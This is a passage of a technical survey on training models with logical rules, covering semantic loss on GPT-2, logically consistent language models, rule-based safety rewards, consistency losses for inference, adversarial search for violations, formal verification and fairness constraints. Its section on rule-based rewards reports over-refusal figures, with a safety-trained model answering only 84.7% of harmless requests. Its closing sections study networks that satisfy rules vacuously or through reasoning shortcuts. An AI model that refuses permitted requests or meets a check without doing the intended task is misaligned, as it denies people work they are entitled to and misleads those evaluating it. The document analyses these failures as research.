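If the sample is (yes, no), the first label has probability 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9 of being "yes" given that the second is "no", and the second has probability 0.1 of being "yes" given that the first is "yes". Treating the labels as independent gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 that exactly one is "yes". The same calculation gives 0.18 for a forbidden sample such as (yes, yes). The average over all samples is 0.756, which is below the true value of 0.9.

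Unlike semantic loss with independent outputs, this loss doesn't push the model to choose one of the two valid answers without evidence. If the model splits its probability evenly between them and gives none to the others, each label is certain once the other is known, so the estimate is already exactly 1.

The approximation can also be badly wrong. Suppose the rule is "not both", and the model gives probability 0.49 to (yes, no), 0.49 to (no, yes) and 0.02 to (no, no). This model never breaks the rule, so its exact loss is zero. But around the sample (no, no), each label has a 0.96 probability of being "yes" when the other is held at "no", so the independent version breaks the rule 92% of the time. One sample in 50 therefore produces a loss of about 2.6. The approximation can also miss violations in texts that look very different from the sample, because a single sample provides little information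 about them.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the approximation on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The approximate distribution had an entropy of 35 bits, compared with 81 for GPT-2 itself, so it covers a much narrower range of texts. Its KL divergence from GPT-2 averaged 4.8 bits, which is low, but divergence in this direction doesn't account for texts that the approximation leaves out. These figures also don't measure how far the estimated probability of obeying a rule is from the true one.

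### Sudoku, routes and toxic text

The first two tests used small recurrent networks that fill in a Sudoku with ten missing entries or draw a route on a Warcraft map, one step at a time. Any route with the lowest total weight counted as correct.

| Network and training (results in %) | Sudokus solved | Cheapest routes | Valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs, labels only | 16.8 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
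| Independent outputs, semantic loss | 22.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Autoregressive, labels only | 22.4 | 62.0 | 76.6 |
| Autoregressive, pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2 | 66.0 | 79.0 |

Predicting the steps in sequence raised the percentage of valid routes by 20 points without any rule, and the loss added another 2.4. On Sudoku, the loss added 5.8 points, but the final figure is about the same as the 28.0% that semantic strengthening achieved with independent outputs.

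In the third test, Ahmed and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic with a rule that forbids every word on a list of slurs and swear words. The baseline was an existing method in which GPT-2 generates 100,000 texts and then trains on the less toxic half. They added their loss to this method. Each model then continued nearly 100,000 prompts 25 times, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

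| Model | All prompts (%) | Toxic prompts (%) | All prompts, listed words blocked (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1 | 67.3 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Trained on less toxic texts | 14.1 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 |
| With pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8 | 20.1 | 9.2 | 28.1 |

Blocking the listed words at prediction time enforces the rule perfectly, but it lowered GPT-2's toxicity figure only from 34.1% to 27.9%, evidently because much toxic text contains none of these words. The loss reduced toxicity far more than blocking did, so something other than enforcing the rule must explain part of its effect.

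The training data may explain this result. In this test, Ahmed and colleagues centred the approximation on the more toxic half of the generated texts, which the baseline throws away, instead of on fresh samples from the model. The new model therefore learned from examples of what to avoid as well as what to imitate, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of these examples from the value of the logical rule. To save memory, the researchers also considered only 470 listed tokens and 10 others at each position.

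### Consistency between stated facts

Asking the model separate yes/no questions avoids the sum over texts. The probability that it answers "yes" to "Is a daffodil a flower?" is a single next-token probability, and the ordinary semantic loss can treat the answers to different questions as independent outputs. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) uses this method to fine-tune models called LoCo-LMs.

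Their main rules are implications, such as "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". As in the shark example, a model could satisfy such a rule by answering "no" to the premise, so they add the premise's known truth value to the rule. If the premise is true, the only allowed answer for both premise and conclusion is "yes", and the loss becomes −ln p₁ − ln p₂, which is the cross-entropy for two labels, one deduced from the other.

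The training data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules, and consisted of 1,072 facts about 7 entities and 2,224 general implications. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), gives the number of groundings as 14,005. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 entities.

The first experiment used Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Training on premises and rules raised its F1 on the conclusions from 0.90 to 0.98, and the share of implications that its own answers satisfied rose from 83% to 99%. Using an external solver to correct the original model's answers raised that share to 91%. After ordinary training on the premises alone, F1 on the conclusions fell to 0.01. About 90% of the facts in the data are false, and the model learned to answer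 "false" to almost everything.

However, that baseline received no information about the conclusions. When both methods trained on 75% of all the facts, including conclusions, both reached 0.99 on the conclusions and 98% consistency. The rules seem to have helped mainly by supplying missing labels.

The second experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and added negation rules, which require the model to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The table gives the F1 score on the facts and the share of implication and negation rules the model satisfied, averaged over four phrasings of the questions.

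| Llama 2 7B | Facts | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

Training on implications alone produced a model that was nearly perfect on facts but gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Combining the rules fixed this but considerably reduced factual accuracy. A model can evidently satisfy one rule in a way that breaks another, so the choice of rules matters a great deal.

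Calanzone and colleagues' method raised the perplexity of Llama 2 by 19% to 28%, although they conclude that it doesn't harm fluency. Ordinary training on the facts did much more damage. For the newer Llama 3.1, they report a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after fine-tuning, which is hard to believe because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

Some of the improvement carried over to other data. After Llama 2 was trained on rules about six broad categories, such as "dog" and "car", its F1 for facts about 432 more specific entities rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and its consistency with implications about them rose from 0.41 to 0.80. But on reversed implications ("if it isn't mortal, it isn't a flower"), consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The test included only properties that the specific entities share with their category, so it didn't measure whether the model had begun to overgeneralise.

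### A logic term that repeats the label

Deshmukh and Gupta (May 2026) reported in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* that semantic loss can stop a model from giving the same answer to every question. They fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 on 50,000 questions such as "A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C?" After ordinary training, the model answered "yes" to all 50,000 test questions and got 27.7% right. With a logic term added to the training loss, its answers varied and it got 70.4% right.

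The logic term reads the causal links from the question, searches for a path from A to C, and penalises the model by −ln (probability of the answer that the search gives). But the same search also produced the training labels. The logic term is therefore identical to the cross-entropy that was already there, and the total loss is

cross-entropy + λ × cross-entropy = (1 + λ) × cross-entropy.

The schedule raised λ from 0.05 to 0.30 during training, which only multiplied the ordinary loss by a factor between 1.05 and 1.30. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its recent size, which should cancel nearly all of this scaling. The different outcomes therefore more likely come from code changes or chance, especially as Deshmukh and Gupta report only one model per setting.

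Their comparison also contradicts their claim that the schedule was essential. The model collapsed and scored 36.8% with λ fixed at 0.05, but with λ fixed at 0.1 it didn't collapse and scored 81.8%, 11 points more than with the schedule. They preferred the scheduled model because the one with λ fixed at 0.1 was weak on graphs with many branches. The scheduled model scored 97.9% on those graphs, but it found only 1 of the 196 true paths and got the rest of its score by answering "no".

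The untuned model had already scored 70.1% on the full test, and answering "no" every time would have scored 72.3%. The study shows how misleading accuracy can be on unbalanced data, but it provides no evidence that logic prevented the collapse, because the logic term added no information beyond the labels.

### Logical consistency of pretrained models

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, published in September 2026, tests language models before any fine-tuning, using the probability from which semantic loss is calculated. It treats a statement such as "a golden retriever is a dog" as true to the extent that the last word is a plausible continuation under the model.

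Raw probabilities are too low for this, because many plausible words compete for the same position. One small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "a computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "a computer is an". The method multiplies the odds by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations, here 53 and 61. This gives about 0.23 and 0.002. (The paper prints 0.58 and 0.001, which don't follow from its formula, but the contrast is clear either way.)

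A model passes an example if its probability of satisfying the rule is higher than it would be if every statement had a probability of 0.5. For an implication, this threshold is 0.75. The researchers tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. No model passed more than 23.1% of the negation examples. Larger models did worse on implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal". The pass rate fell from 79.7% for the smallest Gemma model to 45.2% for the largest.

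The researchers caution against concluding from this that larger models reason less well. A model that gives "dog" and "mammal" a probability of 0.1 each satisfies the implication with probability 0.91 and passes. One that gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.6 satisfies it with probability 0.64 and fails, although it gives both true statements higher probabilities. In the smallest Gemma model, the conclusion was on average 0.17 more probable than the premise, while in the largest it was 0.24 less probable. People probably write "dog" after "a golden retriever is a" more often than "mammal", so a better model of text can score worse on this test.

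The paper also asks what such rules would contribute to training. It defines a rule's informativeness as −log₂ of the share of truth assignments that the rule allows. This is 0.415 bits for an implication and 1 bit for "exactly one of two". A text of n tokens, written as "this token and this token and …", allows only one assignment and has n bits, the maximum. The gradient of semantic loss then splits into three factors:

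gradient of loss = −(chance ÷ P) × 2^informativeness × gradient of P,

where P is the model's probability of satisfying the rule and "chance" is the allowed share of assignments. If P is at least as high as chance, the first factor is at most 1. The second factor then limits how much the logarithm can amplify the gradient of P. The limit is 1.33 for an implication and 1,024 for ten tokens of text. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why next-token training works so well, and that replacing it with weaker rules may not give a stronger signal.

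This explanation is weaker than it looks, because informativeness cancels out. Since 2^informativeness is 1 ÷ chance, the first two factors multiply to 1 ÷ P. If a rule requires ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, then 1 ÷ P is 1,024, but raising one token's probability raises P at a rate of only 1/512. The loss's slope for each token therefore has magnitude 2, the same as if the rule required that token alone. At the same probabilities, the slope's magnitude is 0.67 for an implication and 0 for "exactly one of two", even though the second rule is more informative. The paper notes that an informative rule doesn't always produce a larger update, and it trains no models with these losses. It suggests that richer rules may be most useful for finding which examples a model could learn from.

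### Rules that a model judges

Many rules for chatbots, such as "a refusal should not be judgmental", have no exact formula. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) breaks such rules into simple propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". A second language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the usual reward in reinforcement learning, with weights fitted so that ideal responses score higher than flawed ones. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each sampled response, so the method does not need a count over all texts or a gradient through the rule.

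In a human evaluation, 97.3% of the trained model's responses were free of unsafe content, and it answered 97.0% of the harmless requests. For a model trained on human safety ratings, the figures were 100% and 84.7%, so it was safer but refused far more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, which they used to refine the judge's instructions. On these responses, the judge's average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 94% for the largest, and smaller judges led to more needless refusals. A high reward therefore shows only that the judge classified a response as compliant, whereas a formula would determine whether it was.

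## Rules that relate several examples or cover every possible input

A penalty on each output by itself can't detect a violation that involves several predictions, as with the three sentences about John from the first section. P is "John is on a train to Berlin", H is "John is traveling to Berlin" and Z is "John is having lunch in Berlin". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Pair | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
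|---|---|---|---|
| P and H | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| H and Z | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| P and Z | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Each row is reasonable by itself. But if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z, whereas the model's most likely answer for P and Z is "neutral". At least one of the three answers is wrong, but we can't tell which without labels.

Li and colleagues turn this rule into a loss with the residual product implication, whose truth value is the conclusion divided by the premise, or 1 if the conclusion is at least as large. The premise has the value 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 and the conclusion has 0.20. The loss is the negative logarithm of the truth value:

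max(0, ln 0.80 + ln 0.70 − ln 0.20) = ln (0.56 ÷ 0.20) = 1.03.

The full transitivity loss adds three similar terms, such as one for "if P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z", but all three are zero here. With respect to the raw scores before the softmax, the loss falls at a rate of 0.80 as the "contradiction" score for P and Z rises, but at rates of only 0.20 and 0.30 as the two premise scores drop. Training therefore mostly changes the judgement about P and Z.

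The model's answers can break the rule even when the loss is zero. If both premises have probability 0.6, this term falls to zero once the probability of the conclusion reaches 0.36, and the model can still answer "neutral" with probability 0.6.

The symmetry rule for contradiction has a simpler loss, the absolute difference between the logarithms of the probabilities of "contradiction" in the two directions. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10.

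### Too many groundings to check

With 1,000 sentences, the transitivity rule has 1,000 × 999 × 998 groundings, or about 997 million ordered triples. A batch of 64 sentences contains 249,984 such triples. Each triple combines the predictions for three ordered pairs, so the network needs to make only 4,032 predictions, one for each ordered pair in the batch, though that is still a lot for 64 sentences.

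If training shuffles the sentences into random batches of 64, each pass over the data covers about 0.4% of the triples, so a particular triple comes up about once in 255 passes. Testing with random samples also covers only a small share of the triples. If 100,000 random triples contain no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.003% with 95% confidence, which still allows for about 30,000 violations among the 997 million triples.

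*Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) examines the choice of groundings for knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "France is a neighbour of Spain". WN18RR, a standard test set, has 40,943 entities, so a transitivity rule has about 69 trillion groundings. Some systems keep only the groundings whose premises are all known facts. The paper generalises this approach with adjustable limits on the number of unknown premises and the number of reasoning steps. Raising either limit lets the system prove more facts but quickly enlarges the network of groundings. In the paper's experiments, the choice of groundings often mattered as much as the choice of neurosymbolic method.

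Sentence pairs have no comparable list of known facts, so Li and colleagues sampled pairs and triples of sentences. Random triples rarely satisfy the premise of a transitivity rule, and those that don't usually give no gradient. In the first pass over the data, with all labels available, the transitivity loss was above zero for only 6.8% of the sampled triples. The symmetry loss was above zero for about 98% of the sampled pairs, because it is zero only when two probabilities are exactly equal.

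### Consistency in textual inference

Li and colleagues started from a BERT model that they had trained on two labelled collections, SNLI and MultiNLI. They then trained it again with the labels and added up to three unlabelled sets:

- mirrored pairs, made by swapping the two sentences of each labelled example
- 100,000 pairs of image captions, with the symmetry loss
- 100,000 triples of captions on the same topic, with the transitivity loss

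They measured violations on another 100,000 triples and the pairs taken from them. The table shows averages of three runs with all the labels. "Where it applies" counts only the cases in which the "if" part of a rule holds.

| Training (results in %) | Symmetry broken: all | Where it applies | Transitivity broken: all | Where it applies | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
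| Labels only, trained twice | 19.3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 84.0 |
| With mirrored pairs | 6.2 | 28.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| With caption pairs too | 1.4 | 26.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| With caption triples too | 1.1 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 90.2 | 84.2 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but violations fell sharply. Even with 1% of the labels, the model trained on all three sets broke symmetry on 7.8% of pairs, less than half as often as the model trained on every label without the rules.

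Much of this improvement came from answering "neutral" more often. In one run, the number of caption pairs that the model called neutral in both directions rose from 39,231 to 73,425, while the number it called contradictory in both directions fell from 10,712 to 4,025. Always answering "neutral" satisfies all these rules, and Li and colleagues report that without any labels the losses can push every prediction to "neutral".

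For the rule in the Berlin example, this drift explains nearly all of the gain. Dividing the overall violation rate by the rate where the rule applies gives the share of triples that satisfy the premise:

| Rule (approximate % in one run) | Premise holds: before | After | Broken where it holds: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entails, then contradicts → contradicts | 3.6 | 0.4 | 49.6 | 46.5 |
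| Entails, then entails → entails | 4.4 | 1.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Neutral, then entails → doesn't contradict | 13 | 11 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Neutral, then contradicts → doesn't entail | 11 | 2 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

When the trained model judged that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it still failed almost half the time to conclude that P contradicts Z, but it made this pair of judgements far less often. Li and colleagues argue that "neutral" is the right answer for most random pairs of captions. That is plausible, but the captions have no labels, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of the contradictions the model stopped predicting were correct.

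Searching for sentences that break a rule wastes less computation than sampling sentences at random. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, start from existing sentences and change a word, or delete or insert a phrase. They keep the changes that increase the violation, as long as a language model rates the result as plausible English. Training then alternates between finding such sentences and lowering the loss on them. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI didn't always improve, but on test sets built from adversarial sentences it rose by up to a relative 79.6%. Standard test sets contain few groups of related sentences, so better consistency can't raise accuracy on them much.

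### A constraint loss over pairs in a batch

Relation extraction has a similar problem. A system reads sentences about two entities and predicts how they are related, for example that one is the capital of the other. Each prediction can look plausible on its own even when the system has named two capitals for one country, or treated the same place as a city in one fact and a country in another.

In *Integrating Relation Constraints with Neural Relation Extractors* (2020), Ye, Feng and colleagues computed a loss over pairs of predictions within each batch of 50. They derived their rules automatically from a knowledge base. For instance, two relations may share an object if some entity in the knowledge base is an object of both. This gave 541 rules for an English dataset and 110 for a Chinese one.

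One version of the loss takes two predictions that share an entity and computes the semantic loss over all allowed combinations of their relations. Suppose two facts have the same object, and the network gives "city" 0.9 and "country" 0.1 for one, and "city" 0.2 and "country" 0.8 for the other. If both facts must use the same relation type, the allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the loss is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35. The other version also pushes each pair towards one specific rule.

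The table shows precision among the 100, 200 and 300 most confident predictions, averaged over the three. "Corrected afterwards" means that an optimiser removes contradictions from the finished predictions.

| Training (average precision in %) | English, simpler network | English, stronger network | Chinese, simpler network | Chinese, stronger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 93.7 | 98.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 |
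| Loss over allowed combinations | 94.0 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| Loss towards specific rules | 95.9 | 99.3 | 94.7 | 96.8 |
| No rules, corrected afterwards | 95.1 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| Specific rules, corrected afterwards | 96.8 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 97.3 |

The gains on the Chinese data are large. On the English data, the stronger network was already near 99%, so its gain of 0.5 points is only a few predictions. Ye and colleagues conclude that learning from the rules works better than correcting the output afterwards. However, with the simpler network on English, the loss over allowed combinations did worse than correction. Combining learning from the rules with correction gave the best result in every column.

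The loss left most contradictions in place. On the Chinese test data, the stronger network's contradictory pairs fell 28%, from 21,342 to 15,376. One likely reason is that random batches seldom contain related facts. With about 60,000 training facts and batches of 50, two particular facts land in the same batch about once in 1,200 passes through the data. Ye and colleagues suggest grouping related facts, as Hu and colleagues did for rule distillation, but didn't try it.

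### Rules about points between the training examples

Robustness and monotonicity are two common rules about all possible inputs. Robustness requires that a small change to an image not change its label, and monotonicity might require that a credit score never fall when income rises.

A model can obey a rule at every training point and still break it between them. Suppose the score must rise with income, and a model gives an income of x the score x + sin(2πx). If every income in the training data is a whole number, the sine is zero at each one, so the score equals the income and the rule holds across the training data. But an income of 1.25 gets a score of 2.25, while an income of 1.75 gets only 0.75.

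DL2's experiments on handwritten digits show the difference. Fischer and colleagues tested two versions of robustness on networks trained without rules. One version requires similar outputs for any two images in the dataset that are close, and it held in 97.9% of cases. The other requires a high probability for the correct digit at every valid image within a small distance, and it held in 0%. The two versions also have different output requirements, but a rule that compares images from the dataset can hold simply because few of them are close together. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* adds that such rules leave little to improve when the network already satisfies most of them.

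### Searching for a violation at every step

To train on a rule about all nearby inputs, DL2 looks for a bad one:

1. It takes a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it searches the allowed region for an input that breaks the rule, using projected gradient descent. Each step moves the input in the direction that makes a violation more likely, then moves it back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the region.
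3. It computes the rule penalty at the input it found and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it, together with the usual label loss.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.5, and a network scores the correct label as 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂. The rule requires the score to stay positive when each pixel changes by at most 0.2. The score is 0.5 at the original image. The search lowers x₁ and raises x₂, because both changes reduce the score. One gradient descent step with step size 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0.8). Projection then moves x₂ back to its limit of 0.7, and the score at (0.3, 0.7) is −0.5, which gives training a violation to correct.

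For this simple score, one step finds the worst case. In a real network the slopes change from place to place, so the search can miss a violation. The search is also slow. Fischer and colleagues report that rules about training examples roughly doubled the time per pass, while rules about whole regions increased it about tenfold.

The search finds far more violations than random testing. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them against the rule that no output may change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. Without training on the rule, 85.64% of random nearby images obeyed it, but only 0.49% of the images found by search did. Training with DL2 raised these figures to 98.08% and 92.38%, but lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%.

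They also extended the method from small regions around examples to boxes with separate limits for each input, such as a range of speeds and a range of angles. This suits control systems, whose inputs have physical meanings. They tested it on a controller for a gliding drone. One rule required the drone to pitch up when it was just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The ordinary network broke this rule at every point tested. After training with DL2, the network obeyed the rule at all random points and at 95.31% of the points found by search. The controller's typical error rose from about 3% to 10% of its output range.

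The loss of accuracy remains a problem for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published networks trained to resist small changes to photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. When an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, these networks classify 27% to 64% of the photographs correctly. On unmodified photographs, they classify 82% to 94% correctly, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary reference network.

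### What a formal verifier adds

When a search finds no violation, a formal verifier can determine whether the rule holds. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. For any fixed set of "on" units, the network is a linear function, and the verifier can find its exact minimum over a region. The verifier tries to rule out a violation for every on/off pattern. The number of patterns can double with each added unit, so verifiers use bounds to dismiss many at once, but the computation can still become enormous.

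*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* used such a verifier in May 2026 to compare ways of turning rules into losses. The paper's own logic, QLL, uses values from minus infinity (completely true) to plus infinity (completely false). Suppose a score must be at least 0.7 and is 0.9. DL2's penalty is then max(0.7 − 0.9, 0) = 0, and its slope is also 0. QLL's value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which still rises as the score falls, so a search can follow the slope toward a possible violation.

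The table shows averages over five runs. "Own search" uses the same logic as training, and "QLL search" uses QLL for every network. Pixels may change by up to 0.1, or 0.2 in the rule about unchanged labels.

| Rule and training (in %) | No violation: own search | No violation: QLL search | Proved | Undecided after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correct score above a threshold: labels only | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
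| The same: DL2 | 100 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| The same: QLL | 100 | 100 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Digits, label unchanged: product logic | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same: DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| The same: QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing not mistaken for footwear, or the reverse: DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| The same: QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |

The product logic row shows most clearly that a network can learn to keep the search used in its training from finding violations without becoming robust. That search found no violation for 94.3% of the images, but the verifier couldn't prove the rule for any of them and found violations for nearly all.

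However, the comparison may be unfair to DL2. The search in the 2026 study maximises the penalty for breaking the rule, which is flat wherever the rule holds. Fischer and colleagues originally minimised the penalty for the opposite rule. In the example, the opposite of "at least 0.7" is "below 0.7", whose penalty at 0.9 is about 0.2 and has a slope, so the original DL2 search would not get stuck there. The results for QLL also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points around the 46.0% for unchanged labels.

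Proofs take a long time even for tiny networks. The study used networks with two convolutional layers, of four and eight channels, and verified only a random subset of the test images. Verification still took about 8 days and 19 hours, compared with 3 days and 17 hours for all the training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which trains networks to make such proofs easier, uses networks with seven layers.

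A proof about small changes to one image also does not cover other images, but a proof about a box of sensor readings, as in the collision-avoidance example, covers every reading in the box.

### Rules about averages

Some rules depend on a model's average output over a population, so they can't be checked on an individual input or pair of inputs. For example, a bank may require its model to approve loans at nearly the same rate in two groups of applicants.

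Training has to estimate the averages from batches, and small batches give poor estimates. Suppose the model approves half of each group, so the rule holds exactly. In a batch with 32 people from each group, the difference between the two approval rates has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. With 1,000 people from each group, it is 2.2 points. A penalty on the difference in each small batch therefore mostly penalises random variation. It can also reward the model for giving everyone a similar score, which reduces this variation without making the model fairer.

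Even if every batch satisfies the rule, the population may not:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 24 of 30 approved (80%) | 8 of 10 approved (80%) |
| Batch 2 | 2 of 10 approved (20%) | 6 of 30 approved (20%) |
| Together | 26 of 40 approved (65%) | 14 of 40 approved (35%) |

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an output layer that adjusts the predictions for a whole batch to satisfy a fairness rule. Predictions that are fair within each batch can still be unfair overall if the group proportions differ between batches. The layer guarantees overall fairness if every batch has the same group proportions, which one can arrange by sampling each group separately.

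This is difficult when people apply one at a time or in small numbers. The method then lets individual batches break the rule and keeps a running penalty that grows or shrinks with the violations so far. A batch that favours one group can offset an earlier batch that favoured the other, and the method guarantees fairness across batches over time. A drawback is that an applicant's result can depend on who else is in the batch and on earlier decisions.

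Researchers have no standard, widely accepted method for training deep networks under constraints such as these, according to Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They built a set of test problems from US Census data and compared three recent algorithms that nobody had implemented before.

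## Obeying a rule without learning what it was meant to teach

A network can obey a rule on every test example without learning what the rule was meant to teach. In vacuous satisfaction, the network meets a rule of the form "if P then Q" by never predicting P. When a network predicts intermediate concepts and a rule derives the final label from them, it can also take a reasoning shortcut, in which it gets the label right but the concepts wrong.

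### A digit without labels

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, July 2026) describes a test for vacuous satisfaction. Takemura and Inoue removed every label for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and supplied the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, the original is a 6. The network still learns 9s from labels, so the rule gives it a way to learn 6s. Each training example combined a labelled image of another digit, an unlabelled 6, and the same 6 upside down. They used 10,000 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. They repeated the test with 9 as the unlabelled digit, and again with USPS, a different collection of digits.

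After training with semantic loss, the network never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it satisfied the rule on every test image, but it recognised none of the 6s.

The table compares the other methods. DeepProbLog adds up probabilities much as semantic loss does, NeurASP gets its gradients from a solver for logic programs, and DeepStochLog uses probabilistic grammars. The matrix method is Takemura and Inoue's own.

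| Method (results in %) | Upside-down 6 not classified as 9 | 6s recognised | All digits correct | 9s recognised when 9 is the missing digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 100 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 98.8 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6 | 7.8 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Variational learning | 96.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 0.0 |
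| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 96.2 |
| Matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 65.6 |

A high figure in the first column is not a good sign. Upside-down 6s look like 9s, and without a rule the network classifies two thirds of them as 9s. Most of the methods satisfied the rule by suppressing this answer. DeepStochLog still classified 65% of the images as 9s and satisfied the rule by recognising the 6s.

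No labelled image shows a 6, so ordinary training pushes the probability of "6" towards zero. This makes suppression the easier way to lower the loss, and semantic loss then mostly lowers the probability of the rule's premise. Semantic loss also made the network worse at the other digits. Overall accuracy fell by 12 points, about one digit class's share of the images, possibly because a network that rejects upside-down 6s also rejects many real 9s.

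To detect this failure, one has to check how often the premise holds or test the conclusion directly on some labelled 6s. The satisfaction rate doesn't help detect it, since the rate is higher for semantic loss than for any method that worked. Counting violations only where the premise holds doesn't help either, because with semantic loss the premise never holds.

To remedy this, Takemura and Inoue write the rules as a matrix. "If P then Q" becomes "P and not Q imply z", where z is an extra statement that must stay false. The loss is the cross-entropy between the computed value of z and 0. If P is 0.7 and Q is 0.1, z is 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6 and the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The semantic loss for the same values is 0.99.

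They argue that their method works because it requires each statement to be nearly true or nearly false, which forces the network to commit to a digit. But a network that gives "9" a probability of zero on every upside-down image also meets this requirement, and it satisfies the matrix version of the rule too. They also show that the matrix calculation amounts to Łukasiewicz logic, so their method is fuzzy as well. In the example, it pushes equally on P and Q, while semantic loss pushes about 1.3 times as hard on P as on Q. That difference seems too small to explain 92% against 0%. They compared several fuzzy logics within one system, but only on ordinary digit sums and not on the missing digit, so the cause is still unknown.

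DeepStochLog also recognised more of the missing digits than the matrix method in three of the four tests. On USPS, it found 56.6% of the 6s, compared with 42.4% for the matrix method. When 9 was the missing digit, DeepStochLog found 10.7% and the matrix method found 19.4%.

Zenan Li and colleagues had already described vacuous satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2023) and proposed a form of regularisation to counter it. Takemura and Inoue modelled their missing-digit task on that work and tested its method, listed in the table as variational learning. It recognised none of the missing digits in any of the four tests. This is only weak evidence against the method in general, because Takemura and Inoue developed a competing method and ran the comparison with their own settings.

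### Right sums from wrong digits

Reasoning shortcuts are harder to notice because the final labels are correct as well. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a small example in which a network learns to read digits only from their sums. The training data contain two equations:

- image of 4 + image of 5 = 9
- image of 3 + image of 2 = 5

Suppose the network reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, and also swaps 2 and 3. Both sums are still right. The semantic loss and its gradient are zero, so further training changes nothing. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four kinds of image satisfy both sums, and only one of them is correct.

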